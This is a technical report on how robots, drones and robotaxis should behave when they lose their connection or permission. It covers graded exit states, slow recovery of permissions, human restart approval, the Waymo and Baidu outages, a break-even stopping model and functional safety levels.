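A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt points out that a power failure, a defect or a software error can therefore make it fall, and considers this a physical hazard for robots above 30 kg. Brandt is chief technology officer at Universal Robots, which sells arms that can't fall over, so the company has a commercial interest in this argument. But humanoid makers worry about falls too. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

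For a rough idea of the danger, treat the toppling robot as a stiff rod of height *L* that pivots at its feet. Its top hits the floor at

*v = √(3gL)*

For a robot 1.8 m tall, this is 7.3 m/s, or about 26 km/h, and the fall can hit anyone within 1.8 m.

Neura Robotics wants its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to collapse onto itself when it can't avoid falling. If a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to recover its balance and folds up only if that fails, according to the company's founder, David Reger. Folding up doesn't remove the energy of the fall, but it keeps the robot close to where it stood. The report mentions no tests, and a robot with a dead battery might not be able to control how it folds. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that contains the heavy battery and electronics.

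Losing the connection is easier to handle than losing power. The walking robot that Ding and colleagues tested kept its balance all twelve times they broke its link to the safety controller. But standing still drains the battery, so a walking robot should sit or kneel before the charge runs low.

The *Spot User Guide*, written for an older software version, says that Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot sits down 3 seconds after losing its wireless connection and that its motors shut off after 8 seconds. That is a good exit state on a level floor but may not be on a staircase, and the guide lists signal loss among the conditions that can make Spot fall. Boston Dynamics also warns developers that an abrupt power cut makes the robot drop, and recommends a stop that lets it settle first. Changing the emergency-stop settings while the motors are on also cuts power abruptly, so even a technician's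 routine adjustment can bring the robot down.

### From carrying on to cutting the power

Between ignoring a lost connection and switching off, the delivery robot has several options.

| Response | What the robot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | follows its stored route inside the signed envelope | position, scanner, onboard navigation, a valid lease |
| Narrow the envelope | drives at no more than 0.5 m/s and keeps the lid locked | the same |
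| Finish or undo the current step | clears a doorway, or closes the lid | the sensors for that step |
| Go to a safe place | drives to an approved bay | position, scanner, onboard navigation, a free route |
| Hold still | brakes, monitors its standstill and sounds a signal | brakes, wheel sensors |
| Remove power | engages the brakes and cuts the torque | brakes that engage without power |

The robot can skip responses in the table. If only the edge server has crashed, it can start with the first or second response. If the robot also no longer knows its position, it can't drive to a bay, and the best it can do is hold still. The last response needs almost nothing, so it is the fallback for every other failure.

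All of these responses have to run on the robot, and the hospital has to prepare them before the link fails. The learned controller runs on the edge server, so the robot loses access to it just when it needs to drive to a bay. A simpler navigation program on the robot has to take over, using its own copy of the map, the bay locations and the routes between them.

The robot must also store permission for the return drive. Suppose the hospital wants undelivered medicines back in the pharmacy, and the link fails when the robot is 28 m from the pharmacy bay with 40 seconds left on its driving lease. At 0.5 m/s, it travels 20 m before the lease expires, then stops in the corridor 8 m short of the bay. The signed envelope should therefore contain a separate exit permission that takes effect when the lease expires. Like the small set of pre-approved emergency actions in AuthGuard-R, this permission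 would be narrow. It could allow two minutes of driving towards the pharmacy at 0.5 m/s with the lid locked. Anyone can trigger it by jamming the radio, so it must not allow anything an intruder would want.

Finishing or undoing a step requires more thought. If the link fails while the lid is opening in the handover bay, continuing would release the medicines without a fresh lease, closing could trap a nurse's hand, and stopping would leave the box within anyone's reach. The robot could reasonably stop the lid, wait until a sensor shows that the opening is clear, and then close it gently. Someone has to work this out for each step in advance, because the robot can't receive instructions while disconnected.

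Going to a safe place has risks. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes an optional function that walks Spot back along its recent path after a lost connection, which may bring it into radio range again. The company warns that Spot walks without supervision and may end up in a worse place if something has since blocked the path. If it gets trapped, it may keep trying until the battery runs down. The operator can set a maximum distance, but this is measured in a straight line from where the return began, so Spot may walk further if the path bends.

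AutoReturn can also conflict with the emergency-stop watchdog, which stays active during the return. If the watchdog's limit is 10 seconds, Spot sits down and powers off 10 seconds after the last check-in, even if it is still on its way back. Each setting is reasonable on its own, so an engineer has to check the robot's time limits against each other as well as individually.

### How drones rank their responses

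A drone can't simply brake and wait, so flight software developers have worked out graded responses in detail. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the available actions in order of severity. The table omits the option of doing nothing.

| Action | What a multi-rotor drone does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | informs the ground station | a working link, if anyone is to see it |
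| Hold | hovers | a position estimate |
| Return | flies home | its global position and the home position |
| Land | lands where it is | a local position estimate |
| Disarm | stops the motors | nothing, but it falls if it is in the air |
| Flight termination | sets all outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute | a parachute, to prevent a crash |

For most failures, the drone first hovers for a set time so that the pilot can notice the problem and intervene. If two failures require different actions, the drone takes the more severe action. For example, it lands if one lost link requires it to return and another requires it to land. If the drone loses its position during an autonomous flight, PX4 tries to return, then to land, and finally just to descend, which works without a position estimate.

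Emesent uses a different rule for Hovermap, a laser-scanning unit that can fly a drone by itself. Hovermap has a ranked list of 19 causes and responds to the highest-ranked one that is present. The first four concern its control over the drone, and the response is to regain control or wait for it. A critically low battery ranks eighth, and the response is to land. If Hovermap always chose the most severe action, a critically low battery would make it try to land even when it no longer controlled the drone.

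Hovermap ranks a lost connection to the operator's tablet only thirteenth and doesn't respond to it until the drone has reached its last waypoint. This suits surveys of mines and tunnels, where drones often fly out of radio range. A hospital robot should react much sooner because it has people around it.

Hovermap's response to a blocked route, for example in heavy dust, would also be a poor fit for a hospital. The drone retraces its path for up to 30 m and can't register new obstacles while it does so. The old path is probably still clear in an empty tunnel, but in a hospital corridor someone may have parked a bed on it.

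The robot also needs enough energy to carry out its exit. PX4 can start the return flight when the battery's remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, plus a margin. But this function requires the battery's capacity, which is blank by default. Unless the operator sets it, the function never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning. The delivery robot should therefore confirm before each mission that it can still carry out its exit, and that it has enough charge for the drive back.

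Some drones are set to fall when they lose the connection. According to Betaflight, whose software is popular for small, agile drones, a drone that has lost its signal for longer than a short guard period switches off its motors and drops by default, although the user can choose a landing or a return instead. Crashing a light drone in an empty field is probably better than letting it fly uncontrolled for an unknown length of time, but dropping it over a crowd would be a terrible choice.

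### When someone withdraws permission

A robot may have to give up its mission because it has lost the connection, or because the pharmacist has cancelled the delivery while everything works. In *Physical AI Safety*, published in November by the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that withdrawn permission differs from a fault or a hazard and needs its own exit states.

The right response depends on why the robot has to stop. If a wheel sensor fails, the robot can't trust its speed reading and should stop at once. If a person steps in front of it, it has to brake whatever its permissions are. But when the pharmacist cancels the order, the motors, scanner and map still work, and the corridor may be clear. The robot can then make an orderly exit, whereas an emergency stop would make it an obstacle. While disconnected, the robot can't tell whether the pharmacist has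 cancelled, so once its lease has lapsed, it should act as if the order had been cancelled.

Gill-Lakhowal's other main point is that physical actions aren't atomic. An atomic database operation either happens completely or has no effect. A robot that stops while pouring a liquid leaves a half-full cup, which may itself be a problem.

Factories already have some exits. PackML, a standard set of states for packaging machines, distinguishes between holding, stopping and aborting. ISA-88 does something similar for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Many valves also spring open or shut when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking how much these exits cover. Engineers designed them for known sequences of steps, but a learned controller may combine movements in ways those sequences don't include.

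To find the gaps, Gill-Lakhowal proposes withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit plan. Random timing is useful because designers tend to test the moments they have already thought about. But it is inefficient for short steps. Suppose a mission lasts 120 seconds and the lid moves for 3 of them. A random withdrawal hits that step with a probability of 2.5%, so the probability that 100 tests all miss it is

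*(1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%*

The hospital could avoid this by choosing random moments within each stage, for example 20 while the robot is driving, 20 while it is passing a door and 20 while the lid is moving.

The hospital should run each test with a working link and again with a broken one, to check what happens when the lease lapses. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout the action. An investigator would need the same records after an accident.

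### Contract at once, recover slowly

Suppose the hospital's failing wireless link alternates between 2 seconds of contact and 2 seconds of silence. If the robot regains full permission with the first heartbeat after each gap, it does so 15 times a minute. It speeds up, loses the link, brakes half a second later when the watchdog trips, and starts again. With an acceleration of 1.0 m/s², it covers 2.6 m in each four-second cycle, or 39 m a minute. It could reach room 14 in about 48 seconds, even though the link is down half the time.

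If the robot instead needs 10 seconds of stable contact before it regains any permissions, it never regains full permission while the link is in this condition. It exits, and someone can repair the network.

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli states this principle as "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before it attacks. Jamming degrades its navigation and its view of the target, so it correctly loses permission to attack. Then it receives one clean position reading. If permissions return as easily as they are lost, that one reading restores full permission. An enemy could then gain some control over when the weapon may attack by interrupting the jamming at chosen moments.

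The article is an argument and reports no experiments, but engineers have long used the principle. A thermostat that switched on and off at the same temperature would click constantly, so engineers leave a gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to software agents. Restricting an agent discards all the good observations collected so far, and the agent then needs *k* new ones in a row to regain its permissions. In the paper's tests, this choice substantially changed how long restriction and recovery took.

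The delay should apply only when the robot is regaining its permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows hysteresis during recovery, but says that it must not delay a required protective response to a confirmed critical failure.

"Stable" also needs a precise definition. With ten heartbeats a second, 10 seconds of contact could mean 100 heartbeats in a row without a single loss. If each heartbeat arrives with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of heartbeats until *n* arrive in a row is

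*(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p))*

For *n* = 100 and a loss rate of 1%, this gives 173 heartbeats, or about 17 seconds. At a loss rate of 5%, it gives more than five and a half minutes, although the half-second watchdog would almost never trip on such a link. It makes more sense to restart the 10-second count only after a gap long enough to trip the watchdog.

A fixed waiting time also works poorly when the link keeps dropping. With a 10-second wait, if the link worked for 12 seconds and failed for 2, permission would return in every cycle and last about two seconds. The robot could double the wait after each repeat failure, to 20 seconds and then 40, and ask for a person after the third.

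Slow recovery makes it easier for an attacker to keep a robot idle. A jammer that transmits for 0.6 seconds in every 10 would prevent the delivery robot from completing the 10 seconds of continuous contact it needs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes such attempts to make a system keep restricting itself as authority-denial attacks. Oktenli considers a similar objection, that an enemy could jam continuously to create a safe zone, and replies that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The article's remedy is to define a useful minimum in advance, so that a weapon that may not attack can still navigate, observe or fly back. Likewise, the delivery robot should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing link, so that a jammer can stop the lid from opening but can't strand the robot in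 a fire door.

### Evidence for the restored permission

During the outage, someone may have pushed the robot aside, removed the box or corrected the order. A stable link confirms only that messages arrive, so Oktenli proposes tying each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, such as the sensor data, the navigation solution and the model version. If any of these changes before the robot acts, the permission lapses.

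For the delivery robot, this could mean a new lease for the latest version of the mission, a position confirmed by a floor marker, a closed lid and an unchanged weight on the load sensor. All of these have to be in order. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) explains why an average wouldn't do. In its design for software agents, the system permits an action only if

*the policy selects the action, and every mandatory check returns 1*

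An unknown result counts as a failure. If the checks were combined into a weighted score, an excellent radio signal could allow the robot to set off without a known position.

The gate's age check should also refuse old commands. If the edge server has stored 40 seconds of commands during the outage, they may all arrive when the link returns. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a milder version of this problem for model aircraft. If the pilot moves the flight-mode switch during an outage, the aircraft enters the new mode as soon as the signal returns. The pilot may want this, but the same thing happens if someone knocks the switch by accident.

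A flight log discussed in the ArduPilot forum thread *Failsafe malfunction?* illustrates the risk of trusting a brief recovery. A copter had lost its radio signal when the receiver restored only the throttle channel for about a second. The software treated this as the end of the failure and switched to a mode that relies on a pilot, although the other channels were still dead. When the signal failed again a second later, the copter began to fly home, which saved it from crashing, according to the forum member who read the log. This is one person's reading of one flight, but it closely matches Oktenli's concern.

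Current autopilots guard against this in several ways. Betaflight waits until the signal has been good continuously for a set time. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* says that a copter stays in its failsafe mode after contact returns, until the pilot selects another mode, and ArduPilot's *Failsafe* says the same applies after battery, ground-station and terrain-data failures. After a satellite navigation failure, PX4 first hovers. It resumes the mission if the failure clears during the hover, but it completes any return or landing that has already begun. Hovermap is stricter when it loses its main source of navigation. It waits up to 10 seconds for a replacement, and if it gets one, the drone flies home instead of resuming the mission.

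### When a person has to confirm the restart

After a lost connection, it is better to require human approval only when the robot can't determine from its own measurements whether continuing is safe and permitted. If a hospital required approval every time, and 20 robots each lost their connection twice an hour, the staff would receive 40 requests an hour, too many to review with care.

| What happened | What restores permission |
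|---|---|
| The link failed briefly, and nothing else has changed | 10 seconds of stable contact and fresh checks |
| The lease lapsed, and the robot is waiting in a bay | a new lease from the server, after the same checks |
| Someone pressed the stop button | a person who can see the robot and its surroundings |
| A collision, a hardware fault or a forged message | a qualified person who has found the cause |
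| Repeated losses within a few minutes | a person who has checked the network |

The third row requires a person because the robot may not have detected the danger that made someone press the button. Releasing the button should therefore only make a restart possible, and a second, deliberate action should start the robot. A robot arm should also need a deliberate restart by a person if someone may have reached into its workspace while it stood still.

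If a failure remains unresolved, *Trust Is Not a Score* requires a qualified reviewer either to resolve it or to take over responsibility under a recorded policy. Passing the request to a supervisor doesn't by itself clear the failure. The record lists the reviewer, the outcome, the version of the rules and the reason. The reviewer also needs to see why the robot stopped and what it will do next, so that they don't have to guess from a button that says only "resume".

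A confirmation on the delivery robot should also cover only one incident, so that the robot loses its permissions again the next time the connection drops. By contrast, if a Hovermap operator cancels the low-battery response, it doesn't trigger again until the drone has landed and switched off its motors, although the separate response to a critical battery remains. A drone pilot may need that freedom to choose a landing site.

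## What does a restrictive default cost, and when is another default better?

With a restrictive default, a robot stops or loses some of its permissions when its connection drops. The delivery robot, for example, slows down, keeps its lid locked and eventually parks. This protects the people around it, but it may also delay medicines that someone is waiting for or block a corridor that someone else needs.

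### The case for stopping

When the link fails, the hospital can no longer stop the robot remotely or withdraw approval, and nobody yet knows what is wrong. The cause may be a dead spot in the Wi-Fi, a fire in the server room or an intruder. The robot can't distinguish between these, so letting it carry on by default means assuming that the cause is harmless.

A stop is also easier to verify than continued driving. For a stop, engineers have to test the watchdog, the brakes and the places where the robot might come to rest, while for continued driving they would have to test its navigation in every situation it might meet without supervision.

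Incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis in California give reason to doubt that a driverless car can safely judge for itself when to continue. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. On one occasion, three of them entered a closed part of US Route 101. Waymo said the incidents on that road caused no injuries or collisions. A rule about lost connections would not have helped, because the problem was that the cars didn't respond properly to the construction zones.

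### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding and waits until it gets one. The times below come from a Waymo filing to the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) and from the mayor's text messages, as reported in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

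| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | the first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope |
| about 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 17:00 | requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | the mayor tells Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
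| 20:24 | the chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. These stops totalled at least 53 hours, though Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

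SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is almost twice as many cars as Waymo reports, so the authority probably counted each stop as a separate car. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's remaining 4%.

A few of the stops did far more harm than the rest, so the average harm from a stop is a poor guide to how bad one can be. According to the authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Getting help from Waymo was also slow. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline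 for first responders 31 times.

### Lost connection or too many questions?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and discusses the risk of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Smith gives several possible explanations in a part of *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* labelled as speculation. The wireless links may have failed, the links may have worked but the cars rejected the assistants' suggestions, or the assistants may have had more requests than they could handle.

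An overload of requests is the best-supported explanation for the delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes them to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which the company could hardly have received if every link had failed. Some cars may also have had poor reception, and the figures on requests come only from Waymo. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

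A small excess of requests can cause long delays. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If 150 requests arrived each minute, only 7% above capacity, the queue would grow by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and each new request would take more than two minutes to reach an operator.

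The order in which requests are answered also matters. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from that evening. If car A blocks cars B and C, answering B first doesn't get any of them moving. A system that treats each car separately and answers requests in order of arrival can therefore make a jam last longer than the staff shortage alone would.

A second radio helps if the link is lost but not if the car's questions go unanswered, and extra staff can't help a car they can't reach. Both failures would be covered if the car waited only for a set time and then ran a fallback on board. For example, it could leave the intersection and park in a side street.

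### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had improved staffing for major incidents and trained its hotline dispatchers. It wouldn't say how many people it had added, and it didn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. From July 2026, a state law requires these hotlines to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

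Reducing confirmation requests moves the default towards carrying on. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and it says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day without incident. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about one in 2,300 crossings. A remote assistant presumably confirmed some of those crossings, so they are weaker evidence about cars that decide alone.

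An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could overload the staff and bring down the mobile network at the same time. The blackout marking might then never reach the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

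### Whole fleets at a standstill

Cars that share software and a control centre can all stop at once, unlike human drivers, who make mistakes at different times. This happened to Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. A police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). According to TechNode (2026), some stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

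A car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard. A driver approaching at 80 km/h needs about 69 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s². Nobody reported injuries in Wuhan, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions passengers who waited for hours and videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

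The cause in Wuhan is less clear than in San Francisco. After a preliminary investigation, the police called it a system failure. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, but that Baidu had not yet made an official statement. The case is therefore good evidence of how a mass stop affects a city, but weak evidence about lost connections. According to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, so the stop also affected other companies.

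San Francisco had another mass stop on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after a fireworks show. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a disabled car at one intersection left a line of other Waymos waiting behind it. Human drivers gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it. Each waiting car may have behaved reasonably, since stopping behind a stationary vehicle is usually right, but together they blocked the road.

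In November, Waymo tried suspending service before its cars got stuck. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes a first pause that began only after several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo suspended all service in the city from 4 am, *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports. Waymo lost fares during the second pause, but its cars couldn't block ambulances while they were in the depot. The city has also begun to keep robotaxis out of the area around large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

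### Stops that nobody needed

A nuisance stop is a stop without any real danger. The time lost depends mainly on what it takes to get the robot moving again. If the hospital's 20 robots each lose contact twice an hour and restart by themselves after 12 seconds, the fleet loses 8 of its 1,200 working minutes each hour. If a staff member has to spend five minutes on each stop, the 40 stops take 200 minutes of staff time each hour, which is more than three people working full time.

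Frequent nuisance stops also make the interlock less safe, because they give people a reason to disable it. At 40 stops an hour, staff would see almost 29,000 a month and would have little chance of recognising one caused by a real danger. Every stop delays the person who has to get the medicines delivered, while someone the interlock saves from an accident may never know it. In an extreme case, one ordinarily trained model almost never finished its task with Huang and colleagues' filter.

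An engineer who compares two interlocks should therefore include the time for which each is likely to be switched off. One that prevents 99% of accidents but is off for 30% of the time prevents

*0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 69%*

of them, if accidents are equally likely at any time. A less sensitive one that prevents 90% and is off for only 2% of the time prevents about 88%. The stricter interlock does better in a laboratory and worse on the ward.

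The best remedy is to remove the cause of the stops, for example by adding a second Wi-Fi channel. The hospital should also count nuisance stops and treat a rising number as a fault. If staff need to run a robot without its interlock for maintenance, the robot should record this and reject any mission envelope until the interlock is back on. Waymo's blackout marking is a more careful way to relax a safeguard, because engineers can test the change before it reaches the cars and reverse it afterwards.

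### Jamming

A restrictive default lets an outsider stop the robots by blocking their radio link, without needing a password or signing key. Anyone can stop one delivery robot by standing in front of it, but someone with a jammer can stop every robot in range, possibly from outside the building.

If a permissive default lets the robot carry on indefinitely without contact, a jammer can disable the remote stop button and prevent the pharmacist from cancelling a delivery. Under a restrictive default, jamming leaves the robot idle rather than unsupervised. With a delivery robot, this is usually the lesser harm, but the hospital still needs people who can carry urgent medicines.

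Letting a robot continue for a limited time without contact makes it harder to stop by jamming. Short bursts can easily interrupt a robot that stops after half a second without contact. If the robot may drive for up to 60 seconds on its lease and keeps trying to renew it, an attacker has to block the link almost continuously for a minute. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, so it helps to force an attacker to transmit for longer.

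The objection is more serious for weapons. If a weapon loses permission to attack whenever its link or navigation fails, an enemy can protect an area from such weapons by jamming it continuously.

Oktenli replies that designers can plan a degraded mode in advance, in which a weapon that may not attack can still do other work. The weapon might also be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other kinds would require fresh confirmation from outside. The US weapons directive similarly requires a system that can't complete an engagement within its limits to end it or ask the operator.

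This reply reduces the sanctuary but doesn't remove it, because targets that require outside confirmation remain safe for as long as the jamming works. A commander may have to accept that to avoid hitting the wrong people. Holding fire is most dangerous for a defensive system under attack by many missiles or drones, because the people it protects could be killed. Oktenli therefore wants different recovery rules for such a system and for a loitering munition near civilians. The article includes no trials of either, so how much a degraded mode could still achieve under jamming is unknown.

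### A break-even model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how long a robot should keep running after it loses its connection. Running unsupervised causes an expected harm of 1 unit a minute, and stopping causes a loss of 5 units however long the outage lasts. The robot has no advance information about when the link will return.

If the robot knew in advance how long an outage would last, it would carry on through any outage shorter than five minutes and stop at once for a longer one. The table compares this with three rules that don't require knowing the length in advance.

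| Length of outage | Perfect foresight | Stop at once | Never stop | Stop after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 minutes | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 5 | 60 | 10 |

Stopping after five minutes never causes more than twice the harm of the best choice the robot could make if it knew how long the outage would last. If the outage ends sooner, the harm is the same in both cases. If it lasts longer, the robot accumulates 5 units of harm before it stops, and stopping adds 5 more, for a total of 10 instead of 5.

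Every other fixed waiting time has a worse worst case. A robot that stops after three minutes may do so just before the link returns, which costs 8 units instead of 3. One that waits ten minutes can pay 15 instead of 5. In general, the best waiting time under this rule is

*cost of a stop / expected harm per minute*

The choice of how long a disconnected robot should wait before stopping is a version of the ski rental problem, in which a skier decides when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. Choosing the waiting time at random can lower the worst-case ratio of the expected loss to the smallest loss possible with hindsight from 2 to about 1.58, but then nobody could predict when the robot will stop.

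The formula also shows that a good exit state lets the hospital be stricter. If parking in a bay reduces the loss from stopping from 5 units to 1, the robot should wait only one minute before it stops.

A rule based on records of past outages can improve on the worst-case rule. Suppose 90% of outages last one minute and the rest last an hour. Stopping after five minutes then gives an average loss of 1.9 units, while stopping just after one minute gives about 1.5, close to the 1.4 possible with perfect foresight.

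### Where the model fails

The model adds up harms, including some that a hospital may not be entitled to trade against others. If someone assigns a small enough number to a serious injury, enough punctual deliveries will outweigh it. The hospital should first decide which risks it won't accept whatever the benefit, such as giving medicines to the wrong person, and exclude them with fixed limits. It can then use the model to help with the remaining choices.

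It also assumes a constant risk. If the robot's position estimate gets worse without floor markers, the expected harm may grow, to 1 unit a minute after one minute, 2 after two minutes and so on. Over five minutes this adds up to 12.5 units, and the 5 units from stopping bring the total to 17.5, or 3.5 times the harm from stopping at once. The robot should therefore stop when the accumulated harm reaches 5 units, after about 3.2 minutes. This restores the factor of two, but only if the hospital has estimated the growing risk correctly.

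The largest error in San Francisco and Wuhan would have been to assume that each stop costs the same. Suppose a stopped robot costs 1 unit a minute until a technician restarts it, which takes five minutes. One stopped robot costs 5 units. If 20 robots stop together and there is only one technician, the last waits 100 minutes, and the total is

*5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 units*

or 52.5 for each robot. Waiting ten times as long before stopping would be a poor answer, because the cause of a mass outage may also make unsupervised running more dangerous. It would be better to make each stop cheaper by giving the robots separate bays and letting most of them restart without a technician. When Waymo suspended its service in December, it told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

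### Choosing a default for each task

The right default depends on what could go wrong while the machine is unsupervised, what situation a stop would create, and how many machines would stop at the same time.

| Task | Default after losing contact | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing medicines | refuse at once | the hospital may not be able to get them back |
| Cutting tissue with a surgeon present | hold still at once | the surgeon can take over |
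| Driving along a hospital corridor | continue slowly for a short time, then park | the scanner still works, and a stopped robot can block an exit |
| Carrying passengers in traffic | leave the lane or intersection, then park | a stationary car endangers others and blocks emergency vehicles |
| Surveying an empty mine | finish the route and return | nobody is nearby, and the operator expects to lose contact |
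| Attacking targets near civilians | keep observing or return, but don't attack | a wrong attack is irreversible |
| Defending people against incoming missiles | keep a few responses approved in advance | doing nothing may cost lives |

One machine can need several of these defaults, so the delivery robot has separate leases for driving and for opening its lid.

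## What do safety standards and law require?

The delivery robot's defaults depend on scanners, brakes and timers that can break. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures in protective functions that depend on working electronics or software, such as braking when a scanner detects a person.

Functional safety standards grade each safety function by its rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would stop it from protecting someone when needed. ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for machines, has five grades called performance levels. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL), which cover similar ranges of failure rates.

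| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 50 to 500 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 15 to 50 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5 to 15 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.5 to 5 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.05 to 0.5 |

The last column assumes 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, or 5 million hours in total. At level d, the function may fail dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours, which gives 0.5 to 5 dangerous failures a year across all the robots.

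If a scanner fails while the corridor is empty, nobody gets hurt unless someone steps in front of the robot before the hospital discovers the fault. Suppose each robot needs the function once every 100 hours and a daily test finds every fault, so that a broken function stays in use for about 7 hours on average. Only about 7% of these failures would then leave a robot without the function when it needed it. At level d, this would happen somewhere in the fleet once every 3 to 30 years.

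Designers choose the level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. The delivery robot could break a frail patient's hip, and people use the corridor all day, but most of them can step aside for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. ISO 13849-1 assigns level d to this combination, but would assign level e for patients who can't step aside.

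The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so the failure rates of the parts are added together. If the scanner fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ times, and the drives and brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. The chain must also meet the standard's rules on the circuit's structure, its ability to detect its own faults, single causes that can make several parts fail, and the development of its software.

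### Why the learned controller stays outside

If a designer replaces the scanner with a learned person detector that misses someone in a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, the chain fails 10⁻³ times an hour. That rate is ten times the limit for even the lowest level, and better brakes would not bring it within the limit.

Even that figure would be hard to establish for a neural network. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of many similar relays, but a neural network doesn't wear out. Its errors are systematic, meaning that they come from its design or training. For ordinary software, the standards control such errors by requiring a precise specification and tests that trace back to it. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising people in images, because it would have to define precisely which combinations of pixels are a person.

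Testing alone takes too long. If a function runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about

*3 / T*

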